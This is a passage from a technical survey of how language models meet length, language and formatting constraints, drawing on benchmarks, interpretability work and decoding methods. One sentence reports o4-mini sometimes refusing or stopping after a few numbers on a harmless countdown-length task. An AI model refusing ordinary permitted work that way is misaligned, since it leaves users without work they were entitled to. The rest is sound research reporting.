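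Two explanations fit this pattern. The models may have misjudged their length and so written the wrong amount, or they may have assumed they had complied and repeated the target. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the target was in the prompt.

Xiao and colleagues tested length estimation separately from writing. They collected 1,000 summaries of various lengths from three small models, then gave each summary back to the model that had written it and asked how long it was. The models' estimates got worse as the summaries got longer, and so did their control of length. Llama 3.1 8B was much better at estimating words than tokens, and it also missed word targets by less than token targets. These results suggest that poor estimates cause poor control, but long texts might instead make both tasks harder.

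*Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025) provides weak evidence that models can't count even ten words. Xie and Lee asked 11 models for the length of sentences of one to ten words. Accuracy was at least 95% for one or two words but below 20% for ten. The evidence is weak because the question was "How many tokens are in the sentence above?", but they scored the number of words as the correct answer. A model that took "tokens" literally, or counted the final period, would have been marked wrong.

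### A character counter inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Xie and Lee argue that counting is hard for language models because their architecture has no built-in accumulator. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model can learn a workable substitute. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with lines of a fixed width, as in old emails and court rulings. Such text is common in pretraining data, and predicting it correctly requires detecting when a line is full.

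In one of their examples, the lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51, so the model has to write a line break. If the element were tin, the line would reach only 46 characters and the word would fit. The model solves this in roughly four steps:

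1. It looks up its internal representation of each token, which includes how many characters the token has.
2. It combines these lengths into an estimate of the number of characters since the last line break.
3. It compares that estimate with the width of earlier lines to work out how much room is left.
4. It compares the room left with the length of the word it is about to write, and writes a line break if the word won't fit.

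In the second step, attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, do the counting. At the start of a line, a counting head attends only to the last line break. After s tokens, it begins to spread its attention over recent tokens, and after up to r more, the line break drops out of its range. The head's estimate of the character count is based on about four characters per token. While the head attends only to the line break, it contributes an estimate of about 4 × s characters, and once the line break is out of range, it contributes about 4 × (s + r). With s = 5 and r = 10, these estimates would be 20 and 60 characters. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

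One head gives only a crude estimate, but different heads have different values of s and r, and the sum of their outputs is much more precise. Five heads in the model's first layer accounted for 93% of the variation in the true character count, and 11 heads across the first two layers accounted for 97%. The third step similarly combines several heads, each of which responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line.

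Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this count. When they replaced the internal count with one for a different position in the line, the model's prediction of a line break changed to match. Some counting heads treat "@@", a separator used in records of code changes, as a starting point, as they do line breaks. When the researchers inserted "@@" into an ordinary sentence, those heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next one correctly.

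So at least some language models can count. This one keeps a running count without writing anything down, and uses it to decide what comes next. But the count is an estimate, which the researchers could read from the model's early layers only to within about five characters, or roughly one word. It also gets less precise as a line gets longer. Even a model with an equally good counter for words would often miss an exact target by one, as many models did in the tests by Zhan and colleagues.

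It remains uncertain whether anything similar works across a long answer. The lines in the study had at most 150 characters, and the count restarts at each line break. An answer of 2,000 words has about 12,000 characters, 80 times as many as the longest line. Fixed-width text also repeats the target, because every earlier line is an example of the right width, while a request for 2,000 words states the target only once.

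### Training a model to recognize length

If models lack a good sense of length, training might supply one. A team that overlaps with LIFEBench's tried this on four small models. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = max(0, 1 − |words written − words requested| / words requested)

An answer of 90 words to a request for 100 scores 0.9. As a second task, the researchers showed the model an answer it had written during training and trained it to give the correct word count. The weight on this task was highest at the start of training and fell to zero by the end.

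| Model | LIFEBench score before training | With the length reward | With the reward and the counting task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

Training on the counting task alone made almost no difference, with Llama 3.2 3B going from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5 3B from 46.0 to 46.8. Learning to state the length of a finished text evidently doesn't teach a model to write to length. But models that had first learned to count gained an average of 3.9 points more from the reward afterwards, so recognizing length seems to help only when training also includes the reward.

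The counting task may also have helped by keeping the models' answers varied. With the reward alone, the answers quickly became less varied and progress leveled off. With both tasks, they stayed more varied and the scores kept rising.

The training made some models worse at other tasks. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 82% to 75%, and its IFEval score fell from 86% to 81%. Using the reward alone lowered the IFEval score further, to 73%. The researchers also left out targets of 4,000 words or more because the models couldn't write that much, so the results don't cover the longest requests in LIFEBench.

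### Giving the model a count

A more direct test of the counting explanation is to tell the model how much it has written. If the model meets the length requirement when given a correct count, the lack of a count was a cause of the failure.

Xiao and colleagues did this with software that paused the model at the end of each sentence, inserted the true count so far, and let it continue. The prompt explained what the inserted numbers meant, and the models had no extra training. These are the results for summaries of 100 to 400 words:

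| Model | Average error in words, without counts | With counts | Within 10 words of the target, without counts | With counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 71 | 32 | 8% | 39% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61 | 21 | 6% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 16 | 14% | 43% |

The counts cut every model's error by at least half, which is good evidence that difficulty keeping track of length limits how accurately models meet a target. But when the target was in tokens, Qwen3 4B's average error rose slightly, from 58 to 61, although more of its summaries came within ten tokens of the target.

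Xie and Lee prompt the model to put a number before every word, counting down by one from the target. For a five-word text, it writes 5 before the first word, 4 before the second and so on, then writes 0 and stops. A program removes the numbers afterwards. The model no longer needs to keep track of how many words it has written, because it can subtract one from the last number.

They tried this on requests for texts of exactly 1 to 1,000 words:

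| Model | Exact length, plain request | With the countdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 78% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1% | 72% |
| o4-mini | 42% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2% | 39% |

The improvement is very large for most of these models. The exception is o4-mini, a reasoning model that was already fairly accurate. With the countdown, it hit more targets exactly, but its average deviation rose from 4% to 48% because it sometimes refused or stopped after a few numbers.

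The countdown was less successful on LIFEBench's exact targets. GPT-4.1's share of exact answers rose from 4.5% to 39%, averaged over all ten lengths. Four of the seven models were exact more than 60% of the time up to 256 words, but performance declined at longer lengths. A written count evidently doesn't make a model reliable over thousands of words. It also makes the output much longer, since a 1,000-word text needs 1,000 numbers.

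The countdown doesn't test counting alone, because it also shows the model how much room is left and exactly when to stop. A comparison in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (Yuan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating counting. The paper's method, MarkerGen, uses an outside program to count the words and insert markers such as "[150 words]" as the model writes. The markers get closer together as the text nears its target length. In a 200-word text, they come after 100, 150 and 175 words, and so on.

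When Qwen2.5 32B wrote the markers itself, without the outside program, its answers were off by 16% to 35% on average, depending on the spacing of the markers. With correct markers, they were off by only 4% to 5%. An ordinary prompt, with the best of several attempts selected, gave an error of 9%, so the model did worse with incorrect counts than with no counts.

Part of this difference may come from the definition of a word. Yuan and colleagues count punctuation marks as words, so one of their examples, which contains a comma and a period, has 16 words instead of the usual 14. A model that counted the usual way would be about 12% off on that sentence even if it counted correctly. This could account for much of the error when the model numbered every word, but not for the larger errors when its markers were further apart.

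### What a correct count leaves unsolved

Models still miss length targets when they are given correct counts, so missing counts can't be the only problem. Across four tests and five models, answers written with the full MarkerGen method were off by an average of 5.6%, or about 11 words in a 200-word text. With Xiao and colleagues' feedback, fewer than half of the summaries came within ten words of the target. Some of that error is probably due to timing, since the model received a count only at the end of a sentence, and one sentence can easily have 20 words.

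The rest of the difficulty is probably in planning the content. To end at 200 words, a model has to be finishing its last point around word 190. With a count, the model can detect that it is near the limit, but this doesn't help if it began the point too late. Xiao and colleagues noticed that on general questions, models with feedback sometimes kept writing until they reached the target, regardless of the answer's quality.

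Results on quality also suggest that planning content is a separate problem from counting. With the countdown, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length on 75% of general requests, up from 10%, but an LLM judge's average rating fell from 4.84 to 4.06. When Xie and Lee let the model write a free draft before the numbered version, it was exact on 67% of requests and its rating rose to 5.33, higher than with a plain prompt. MarkerGen similarly has the model plan, write a full answer without strict regard to length, and then rewrite it with the markers. Without the unrestricted draft, Qwen2.5 32B's average length error fell from 4.5% to 2.7%, but the quality of its answers also fell, from 4.54 to 4.28 out of 5.

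Yuan and colleagues nevertheless attribute about 0% of the length error to planning, 48% to miscounting, 45% to misidentifying words, and 7% to failing to bring the text into line with the target. But they measured planning by asking the model to assign a number of words to each part of its answer, then checking whether the numbers added up to the target. This tests addition, so a model could pass even if it gave 80 words to a point that needs 150. The share for misidentified words is also doubtful, because it depends on counting punctuation.

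The paper's own data show that planning can affect how closely a model meets a length requirement. Writing a plan first reduced the length error by 8.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5 32B, 5.3 points for GPT-4o and only 0.6 points for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-4o mini, it increased the error by 2.1 points.

Models may also represent the length of an answer before they begin writing it. In the LARFT study, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict an answer's final length from the internal state of Qwen2.5 7B at the first token. From about the tenth layer onwards, their predictions correlated with the actual length, most strongly in the model they had trained. But the prompt included the requested length, and the trained model usually came close to it. The predictions may therefore reflect only the requested length, not how the model will fill it.

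## Language: answering in the language requested

To follow "write only in Spanish", a model doesn't have to count anything; it just has to keep choosing Spanish words. Most models can write good Spanish, but they sometimes use another language anyway, which researchers call language confusion.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) distinguish three forms of language confusion. If a user asks a question in Arabic, the model may write the whole answer in English, write some lines in Arabic and others in English, or insert single English words into an Arabic answer.

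Some users name the language they want, as in "Reply in Hindi", while others write in Hindi and expect a reply in Hindi. If a prompt mixes two languages, the model has to infer which one the user wants.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Marchisio and colleagues built the first standard test of these failures. It has 2,600 prompts written in the language of the expected answer and 4,500 English prompts that ask for an answer in another language. Together they cover 15 languages. A program called fastText identifies the language of each line, and the main score is the line-level pass rate (LPR):

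LPR = answers with every line in the right language / all answers

Suppose a model writes ten answers that should be in Hindi, each five lines long. One is entirely in English, another has one English line, and the other eight are entirely in Hindi. The LPR is 80%, although 44 of the 50 lines (88%) are in Hindi.

A second score, the word-level pass rate, covers only the answers that pass the line test. If one of those eight answers contains a stray English word, the rate is 7/8, or 87.5%.

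These are the line-level pass rates of some models from 2024:

| Model | Prompt in the target language | English prompt naming the language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3% | 95.4% |

Llama 3 often replied in English, even to German prompts, and it passed only 31% of those. Llama 3.1 is the same size but almost never switched to English, so the difference must come from training.

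Models did worse when an English prompt asked for another language, mainly because some of these prompts were complex. GPT-4o passed 97% to 98% of the simpler prompts and 82% of the complex ones. Prompt length made no clear difference. The position of the request mattered, at least for Command R, which passed about 85% of prompts with a separate instruction such as "Respond in French" but only 69% of those that named the language within the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

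### Scores for newer models

Leading models from 2025 rarely switch to the wrong script. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had commercial models translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They used only sentences whose human translation contains no Latin letters, so any Latin letters in a model's translation were probably a mistake.

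| Model | Answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters | Answers with stray Latin letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Grok 4 | 0.18% | 1.21% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

Each answer was a short translation, so the rates could be higher for longer texts.

Strong models also do well when a prompt names the language. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and all nearly always answered in the language named. The test checks only the main language of an answer, so a stray foreign word doesn't count as a failure.

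Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 date from 2025, and none of these studies covers a flagship model released in 2026. But for strong models, answering in a named language seems to be one of the easier form constraints to follow.

### What happens at a switch

Researchers use the term "confusion point" for the place where an answer switches to the wrong language. Zhang and colleagues examined Qwen3 8B's next-token probabilities at these points. The most probable token was in the wrong language 56.74% of the time, but at least one of the three most probable tokens was in the right language 99.29% of the time.

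So the model could nearly always have continued in the right language, and it failed because of how it ranked the possible next tokens. The figures don't show whether the right-language token was also a suitable word.

Chance sometimes plays a part in which language a model uses. In 15 Chinese answers from Command R, Marchisio and colleagues found nine confusion points. The software chose among 3.6 tokens on average at these points and 1.6 elsewhere, which suggests that the model was less certain at the confusion points. They also raised the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes less probable tokens more likely to be picked, and Command R's word-level pass rate fell from 97% to 87%. For Qwen3 8B, however, always picking the most probable token reduced the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

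Part of the reason a wrong token can rank first is how models score tokens. A model stores a vector (a list of numbers) e for each token and compares it with its internal state h:

score = |h| × |e| × cos(h, e)

The cosine measures how well the token fits the current state, and |e| is the length of the token's vector. Suppose a Thai token has a cosine of 0.50 and a length of 1.0, while a Chinese token has a cosine of 0.45 and a length of 1.2. Since |h| is the same for both, their relative scores are 0.50 and 0.54, so the Chinese token scores higher even though it fits the current state less well.

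In Qwen3 8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 4.6% of Latin-script tokens and 0.14% of tokens in other scripts. This gives Chinese an advantage over Thai or Hebrew, but it can't explain why models mix Chinese and English. It also doesn't explain why Chinese or Japanese characters appeared in 0.38% of GPT-OSS 20B's answers to coding problems in Arabic and Hebrew, since none of that model's Chinese or Japanese tokens are in the longest 5%.

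### Blocking the wrong tokens

The Language Confusion Gate is a small network that works alongside a language model without changing it. It sorts all tokens into four groups: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, and everything else. Before each token, it does the following:

1. It reads the model's internal state and predicts which groups the next token could belong to.
2. If a token that the software might pick belongs to a group the gate has ruled out, the gate blocks that group.
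3. It never blocks symbols, the "everything else" group or the script of the preceding text. It also does nothing if none of the model's most probable tokens belong to a group it predicted.

Zhang and colleagues trained the gate on the language model's own most probable tokens, after removing the effect of vector length. They then repeated the translation test:

| Model | Stray Chinese or Japanese, before | After | Stray Latin letters, before | After |
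| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.5% | 0.1% | 12.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 0.4% | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Translation quality stayed the same or rose slightly. The gate only blocks tokens, so the language models generated the replacements. This is strong evidence that the models had the ability to stay in the right language.

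The gate can't distinguish languages that share a script, so it wouldn't prevent an English introduction to a Spanish answer, like the one in the sky example.

### Where in the network the language is set

A language model computes each token in a series of layers. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) used a tool that converts the internal state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. They applied it to Llama 3 8B answering questions in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese.

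English tokens dominated the early and middle layers for all four languages. In correct answers, the target language overtook English in the last few layers, but at confusion points it did not.

Nie and colleagues then replaced only the wrong token at the confusion point with one from a version of the model that had multilingual instruction tuning, and let the original model continue. This raised the line-level pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%. One token can therefore determine the language of much of what follows, as one would expect, since the model continues from its own text.

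Silencing 100 neurons, out of 14,336 in each layer, had an even larger effect. It raised the share of lines in the right language from 36% to 78% across 14 languages and lowered accuracy on a test of language understanding by 1.5 points.

*Mitigating Language Confusion through Inference-time Intervention* attributes wrong-language answers to the imbalance between languages in English-heavy training text, but a comparison by Marchisio and colleagues suggests that later training matters more. On prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese, Llama 2 70B passed the line test 98.5% of the time before instruction tuning and 6% of the time after it.

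They also tuned the base version of Command R themselves:

| Training | Line-level pass rate, prompt in the target language |
| --- | --- |
| None | 86% |
| Instruction tuning in English only | 78% |
| The same, then preference training in English only | 74% |
| Instruction tuning with 10% other languages | 98% |

English dominates the model's middle layers, perhaps because the pretraining text is mostly English. Whether the model answers in English seems to depend more on later training, and a modest amount of data in other languages can largely prevent unwanted English answers. When an English prompt named the language to answer in, the two kinds of instruction tuning did equally well (78%), perhaps because the model only had to follow an English instruction.

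### Steering the internal state

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, change the language of an answer by adjusting the model's internal state. They ran the same sentences through a model in many languages and averaged the internal states for each language at each layer. They then averaged these averages over all the languages to get a vector for the content that the translations share, and subtracted it from each language's average to get a vector r for the language itself.

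If the prompt is in one language (the source) and the answer should be in another (the target), the method changes each internal state as follows:

new state = old state + α × (r_target − r_source) / |r_target − r_source|

The fraction gives a direction from the source language to the target, and α sets how far to move. In one example, Llama 3.1 was asked in French to explain in German why a helium balloon rises. It answered in French without steering and in German with it.

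In tests on three small models and 18 languages, the method reduced language confusion and largely preserved task performance. Someone has to specify the target language, so the method doesn't help when the model must infer it.

(Sterz and colleagues describe the line-level pass rate as the share of lines in the right language, which differs from the original definition.)

### When the language is left unstated

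People who speak several languages often mix them in a prompt. Oh and colleagues examined 335 conversations that mixed Korean and English, and only 45 specified the language of the answer. Their OLA test measures whether models infer the right language. Some of its questions are mainly in one language with a few words from the other, such as an English question about exercise that uses the Korean word for "warm-up set". Native speakers judged which language the answer should be in, and Oh and colleagues kept only questions on which at least two of three agreed.

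Models answered mainly Korean questions in Korean over 99% of the time. They did much worse on mainly English questions:

| Model | Mainly English questions answered in English |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 57% |
| EXAONE 4 32B | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% |

The two leading models did worst, although both can write English. Models tended to answer in the language of the prompt's last word, and they answered in Korean more often when more of the prompt's characters were Korean. The problem also occurs with Chinese. GPT-5.1 answered in English only 9% of the time when an English question contained Chinese words.

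Llama 3 had the opposite problem of answering in English too often. Training to fix this may have overcorrected. Oh and colleagues found that preference-trained models favored Korean more than their base versions did, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

In another part of the test, the user gives an instruction in one language about a text in the other. Someone who asks in Korean for a summary of an English article probably wants the summary in Korean, while someone who asks in Korean for edits to an English draft wants the revised text in English. The five models answered in the correct language 58% to 68% of the time.

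Stating the general rule in the prompt helped some models and harmed others. On the mainly English questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 22% to 97% and GPT-5.1's from 24% to 41%, but Qwen2.5's fell from 75% to 26%. Asking models to decide on a language before answering often made them worse. Training OLMo on about 1,100 examples raised its score by 8 or 9 points.

These failures don't break a rule the user stated, but the native speakers still rated a wrong-language answer as more than a trivial problem for over 92% of the questions.

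Solved examples in the prompt can also influence the language of an answer. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave four examples in various languages to each of six models with up to 4 billion parameters. The models had more trouble answering in languages with non-Latin scripts, but examples in those languages caused less confusion than examples in Latin-script languages. The results varied considerably between models, and the similarity between the example language and the answer language had little effect.

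Marchisio and colleagues also found that examples in the prompt can help or harm, even when they are in languages other than the target. Five examples raised the pass rate of Command R's base version from 1% to 95% on English prompts that named the language to answer in. But a single example lowered the finished version's pass rate from 99% to 68% on prompts written in the target language.

### Language mixing in reasoning models

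A reasoning model can write its reasoning in one language and its answer in another. But in some small models, the answer also switches languages when the problem gets harder.

Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave models mathematics problems in eight languages at four levels of difficulty. The prompts told them to think and answer in the language of the problem. These are two results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B:

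| Language and level | Answers in the right language | Correct solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bengali, easiest | 98.1% | 47.5% |
| Bengali, second | 0.5% | 50.9% |
| Swahili, easiest | 85.3% | 4.5% |
| Swahili, second | 1.6% | 35.7% |

The model solved more of the harder problems than of the easier ones, apparently because it had switched to a language it reasons better in. The two levels contain different problems, so this isn't a direct comparison of languages, but accuracy would normally fall as problems get harder.

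Even when the model was allowed to think in any language, it sometimes answered in the wrong one. For six of the eight languages, fewer than 90% of its answers to the hardest problems were in the right language.

Such collapses aren't inevitable in reasoning models. Qwen3 30B never reasoned in Arabic, yet for each of the eight languages, at least 90% of its answers to the hardest problems were in the right language. The three models without reasoning had no sudden collapses either. All eight models in the study were fairly small and open-weight, so the results may not apply to leading models.

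Training can encourage this kind of mixing. If a program rewards a model only for correct solutions, and the model reasons better in English or Chinese, the reward favors switching to that language. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages heavily during training. Its developers added a reward for keeping to one language, which measurably reduced performance.

### When foreign words are correct

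A response in the requested language can correctly include foreign words. A Korean explanation of programming may need to mention Python, a Japanese writer may use the English abbreviation "AI", and a language lesson has to quote the language it teaches. A detector that counts all of these as errors will overestimate language confusion.

Scores can change greatly depending on whether English counts as an error. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four small models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. 96.7% of answers passed when they ignored English and counted only other foreign scripts as errors, but 63.3% passed when they counted any English as an error. Most of the answers that failed the stricter test contained English and no other foreign script, but the scores don't show how much of that English was appropriate.

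A complete ban on English may also lower a model's accuracy on other tests. Choo and colleagues trained the models to avoid wrong-language tokens at confusion points. When the training allowed English, the pass rate rose to 99.2% and average accuracy on other tests hardly changed (58.4% before, 58.1% after). When the training treated English as an error, the stricter pass rate rose to 77.6%, but average accuracy fell from 58.2% to 56.2%.

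The gate also removes some legitimate English. It would have allowed the English in 86.7% of the translations where human annotators judged that Qwen3 8B had used English appropriately.

To avoid overcounting, Marchisio and colleagues removed prompts about code and many Western topics and made their word detector ignore capitalized words, which are often names. Zhang and colleagues still chose not to use the benchmark because some of its prompts call for mixed languages and its detector sometimes misidentifies a language.

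The benchmark can also miss real errors. It doesn't check lines of four words or fewer, so "Here you go:" above a Hindi answer would pass. It checks at most the first 100 tokens of an answer. In languages with Latin script, its word test detects only characters from other scripts, so it would miss a single English word in a Spanish answer.

The objection is strongest for counts of single words. It can't explain why Llama 3 answered German questions in English, or why a model almost stopped answering in Bengali when the problems got harder. The user's wording also matters, because "reply in Spanish" allows an English product name but "write only in Spanish" arguably doesn't.

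## Formatting: lists, markup, JSON and punctuation

An answer in the right language can still break a formatting rule. Some formatting rules cover visible layout, such as lists, headings and tables. Others require a notation that software can read, such as JSON or XML (which marks each field with tags in angle brackets), and some restrict punctuation.

| Kind of rule | Instruction | Typical violation | Competing habit |
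| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible layout | "Write plain text without headings" | A title that starts with "##" | Answering in Markdown |
| Machine-readable output | "Return only JSON" | A correct object inside a code fence | Displaying code for a human reader |
| Punctuation | "Use no commas" | One comma in the third sentence | Ordinary sentence structure |

Markdown marks layout with symbols, such as asterisks for bold text, "##" for a heading, and a code fence (a line of three backticks above and below a passage) for a boxed passage. Chat apps turn these symbols into layout, which helps people read the answer. Training has probably strengthened models' habit of using Markdown, since raters see the finished layout and some reward models favor bold text. But if a model puts JSON in a code fence, a program that parses the answer as JSON receives the raw backticks and rejects it.

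### Lists, headings and tables

In *AGENTIF*, which takes its instructions from real agent applications, 10 of the 15 models satisfied formatting constraints more often than semantic ones, a category that includes required keywords. For o1-mini, the best model overall, the rates were 66.1% for formatting constraints and 59.1% for semantic ones. Both rates are low partly because the instructions are long, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study doesn't report results for lists or tables separately.

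*The Format Tax* tested a simple Markdown layout, which for mathematics problems was a "Reasoning" heading followed by an "Answer" heading, with no other subheadings. Averaged over three sets of problems, six open-weight models produced the required Markdown 46.5% of the time, compared with 65.0% for JSON and 60.7% for XML. The models can certainly write Markdown headings, so the cause may be, as with the dash lists, a tendency to use a different layout. They may have added headings of their own, as they would in a chat.

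### JSON and code fences

Most models now write valid JSON when the rules are simple. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, which lists the fields an object must have and the type of each value. The share of answers that matched the schema ranged from 85.8% for GPT-OSS 20B to 99.97% for GPT-5.4, with a median of 97.5%.

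The values inside the objects were much less reliable. Even the best model, GLM-4.7, got only 83.0% of them exactly right. Unlike in most tests, models met the form constraint more reliably than they got the content right. The scoring was strict, since "United States" counted as wrong where the expected value was "American". Accurate values are also much harder to get right than the keywords that most tests count as content.

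Failures are more common when the schema has stricter rules. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. The prompts asked for JSON only and gave a schema that limited the length of some fields and the characters allowed in an identifier. If an answer failed, the software returned the error and let the model try again, up to three times.

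| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Code fence around the JSON |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Code fence around the JSON |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Returned the schema instead of an answer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Text too long for its field |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Identifier in the wrong pattern |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Text too long for its field |
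| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Identifier in the wrong pattern |

Of the 1,126 failures, 681 involved a code fence, and only one was a plain syntax error. So these models can write JSON, but some of them format it as they would for a person. Most of the failures (878) came from Haiku 4.5, which put a fence around all 475 of its first attempts. After the software returned an error, 165 of its second attempts still had a fence, but none of its later attempts did.

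Newer models don't always write fewer code fences. Sonnet 4.6 wrote none in 502 attempts, but they were the most common failure for its successor, Sonnet 5.

When Verma removed the fences, only 48.0% of the fenced answers were valid, and nearly all the others had text too long for its field. So the fence alone caused about 29% of all failures, and many of the rest broke a length limit. Sonnet 4.6 usually missed by a small margin. In one field with a 250-character limit, its overlong texts were 9% over on average.

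In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to solve school mathematics problems and return the answers in JSON. It solved 95.7% of the problems, but a program could read none of its answers because the model had put every one in a code fence.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding makes it impossible for the model to follow such a habit. It requires a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid text. Before each token, the software does the following:

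1. It uses the grammar and the text so far to work out which tokens could come next.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, then picks a token as usual.

In symbols, for a possible next token x:

new probability of x ∝ model's probability of x × (1 if the grammar allows x, otherwise 0)

Suppose the question is whether a tomato is a fruit, and the grammar allows only `{"fruit":"yes"}` and `{"fruit":"no"}`. The example uses invented probabilities and treats each piece as one token.

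| Text so far | What the model would write | What the grammar allows | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | "Sure" 60%, code fence 30%, `{` 10% | `{` | `{` 100% |
| `{` | `"fruit":` 90%, `"answer":` 10% | `"fruit":` | `"fruit":` 100% |
| `{"fruit":` | `"botanically"` 60%, `"yes"` 30%, `"no"` 10% | `"yes"` or `"no"` | `"yes"` 75%, `"no"` 25% |
| `{"fruit":"yes"` | `}` 80%, a comma 20% | `}` | `}` 100% |
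| `{"fruit":"yes"}` | A closing note 70%, end token 30% | End token | The answer stops |

Constraining the output with a JSON grammar prevents the model from adding an introduction, a code fence or a closing note. It also guarantees valid syntax, as long as the model finishes the object before it runs out of tokens.

Enforcing the schema doesn't guarantee that "yes" is correct. In the third step, it blocks the model's preferred answer, which was arguably the most accurate. A schema also can't express some rules. Verma required one field to state the number of items in another, and JSON Schema, the standard language for describing JSON objects, can't express that. A program has to check such rules after the model has finished.

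An answer can follow the required format and still be useless. In *The Format Tax*, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 percentage points when its developer's software enforced an XML grammar. The model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged. It did fine with enforced JSON, so its training had probably prepared it only for JSON.

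Singh and colleagues found that enforcing a schema had mixed effects when models extracted data from meeting transcripts. The share of valid answers rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The share of correct values changed by at most 3.3 points for any of the three models tested.

### What this implies about the cause

Across the six open-weight models in *The Format Tax*, constrained decoding raised the share of answers in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%. The share of correct answers, counting those in the wrong format, hardly changed (from 57.3% to 55.7%). This suggests that when a model gets the format wrong, it has usually still solved the problem.

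Valid output produced under a grammar is weaker evidence that the models could have written the format themselves, because a grammar would force valid syntax even from a model that had never learned JSON. Better evidence comes from models that corrected their formatting without software blocking any tokens. Haiku 4.5 dropped its code fences after one or two error messages. Galeone and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite GPT-4o's instructions several times in response to GPT-4o's failures, and the share of answers that were both correct and readable rose from 0% to 95.2%.

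Their results for Gemma 2 9B also suggest that the prompt matters more than the blocking. With a JSON grammar but no mention of JSON in the prompt, only 15% of its answers were both correct and valid, compared with 87% when it had rewritten instructions and no grammar. (Galeone and colleagues developed the rewriting method, so they had an interest in this comparison.)

### When a punctuation ban makes answers worse

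Models usually obey punctuation rules, but Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues found in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) that obeying can make answers much less informative. They asked seven models 40 questions that call for detailed answers, such as explanations and comparisons, and added bans on commas, colons, semicolons, bullet points, the word "the" or connecting words such as "however". The models complied with most of the bans over 90% of the time.

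An LLM judge then compared each answer with one the same model had written without the ban, and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. The average loss ranged from 14% for Mistral 7B to 48% for Qwen2.5 7B. (The 14% comes from GPT-4o mini as the judge. GPT-4o, which supplied the 48%, put Mistral's loss at 17%.) These are GPT-4o's results for three of the models:

| Ban | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
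| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commas | −23.5% | −31.0% | −71.0% |
| Semicolons | −12.8% | −25.6% | −41.5% |
| The word "the" | −20.4% | −24.2% | −50.7% |
| Bullet points | −2.8% | −16.8% | −18.4% |
| Average of all eight conditions | −17.4% | −25.9% | −48.1% |

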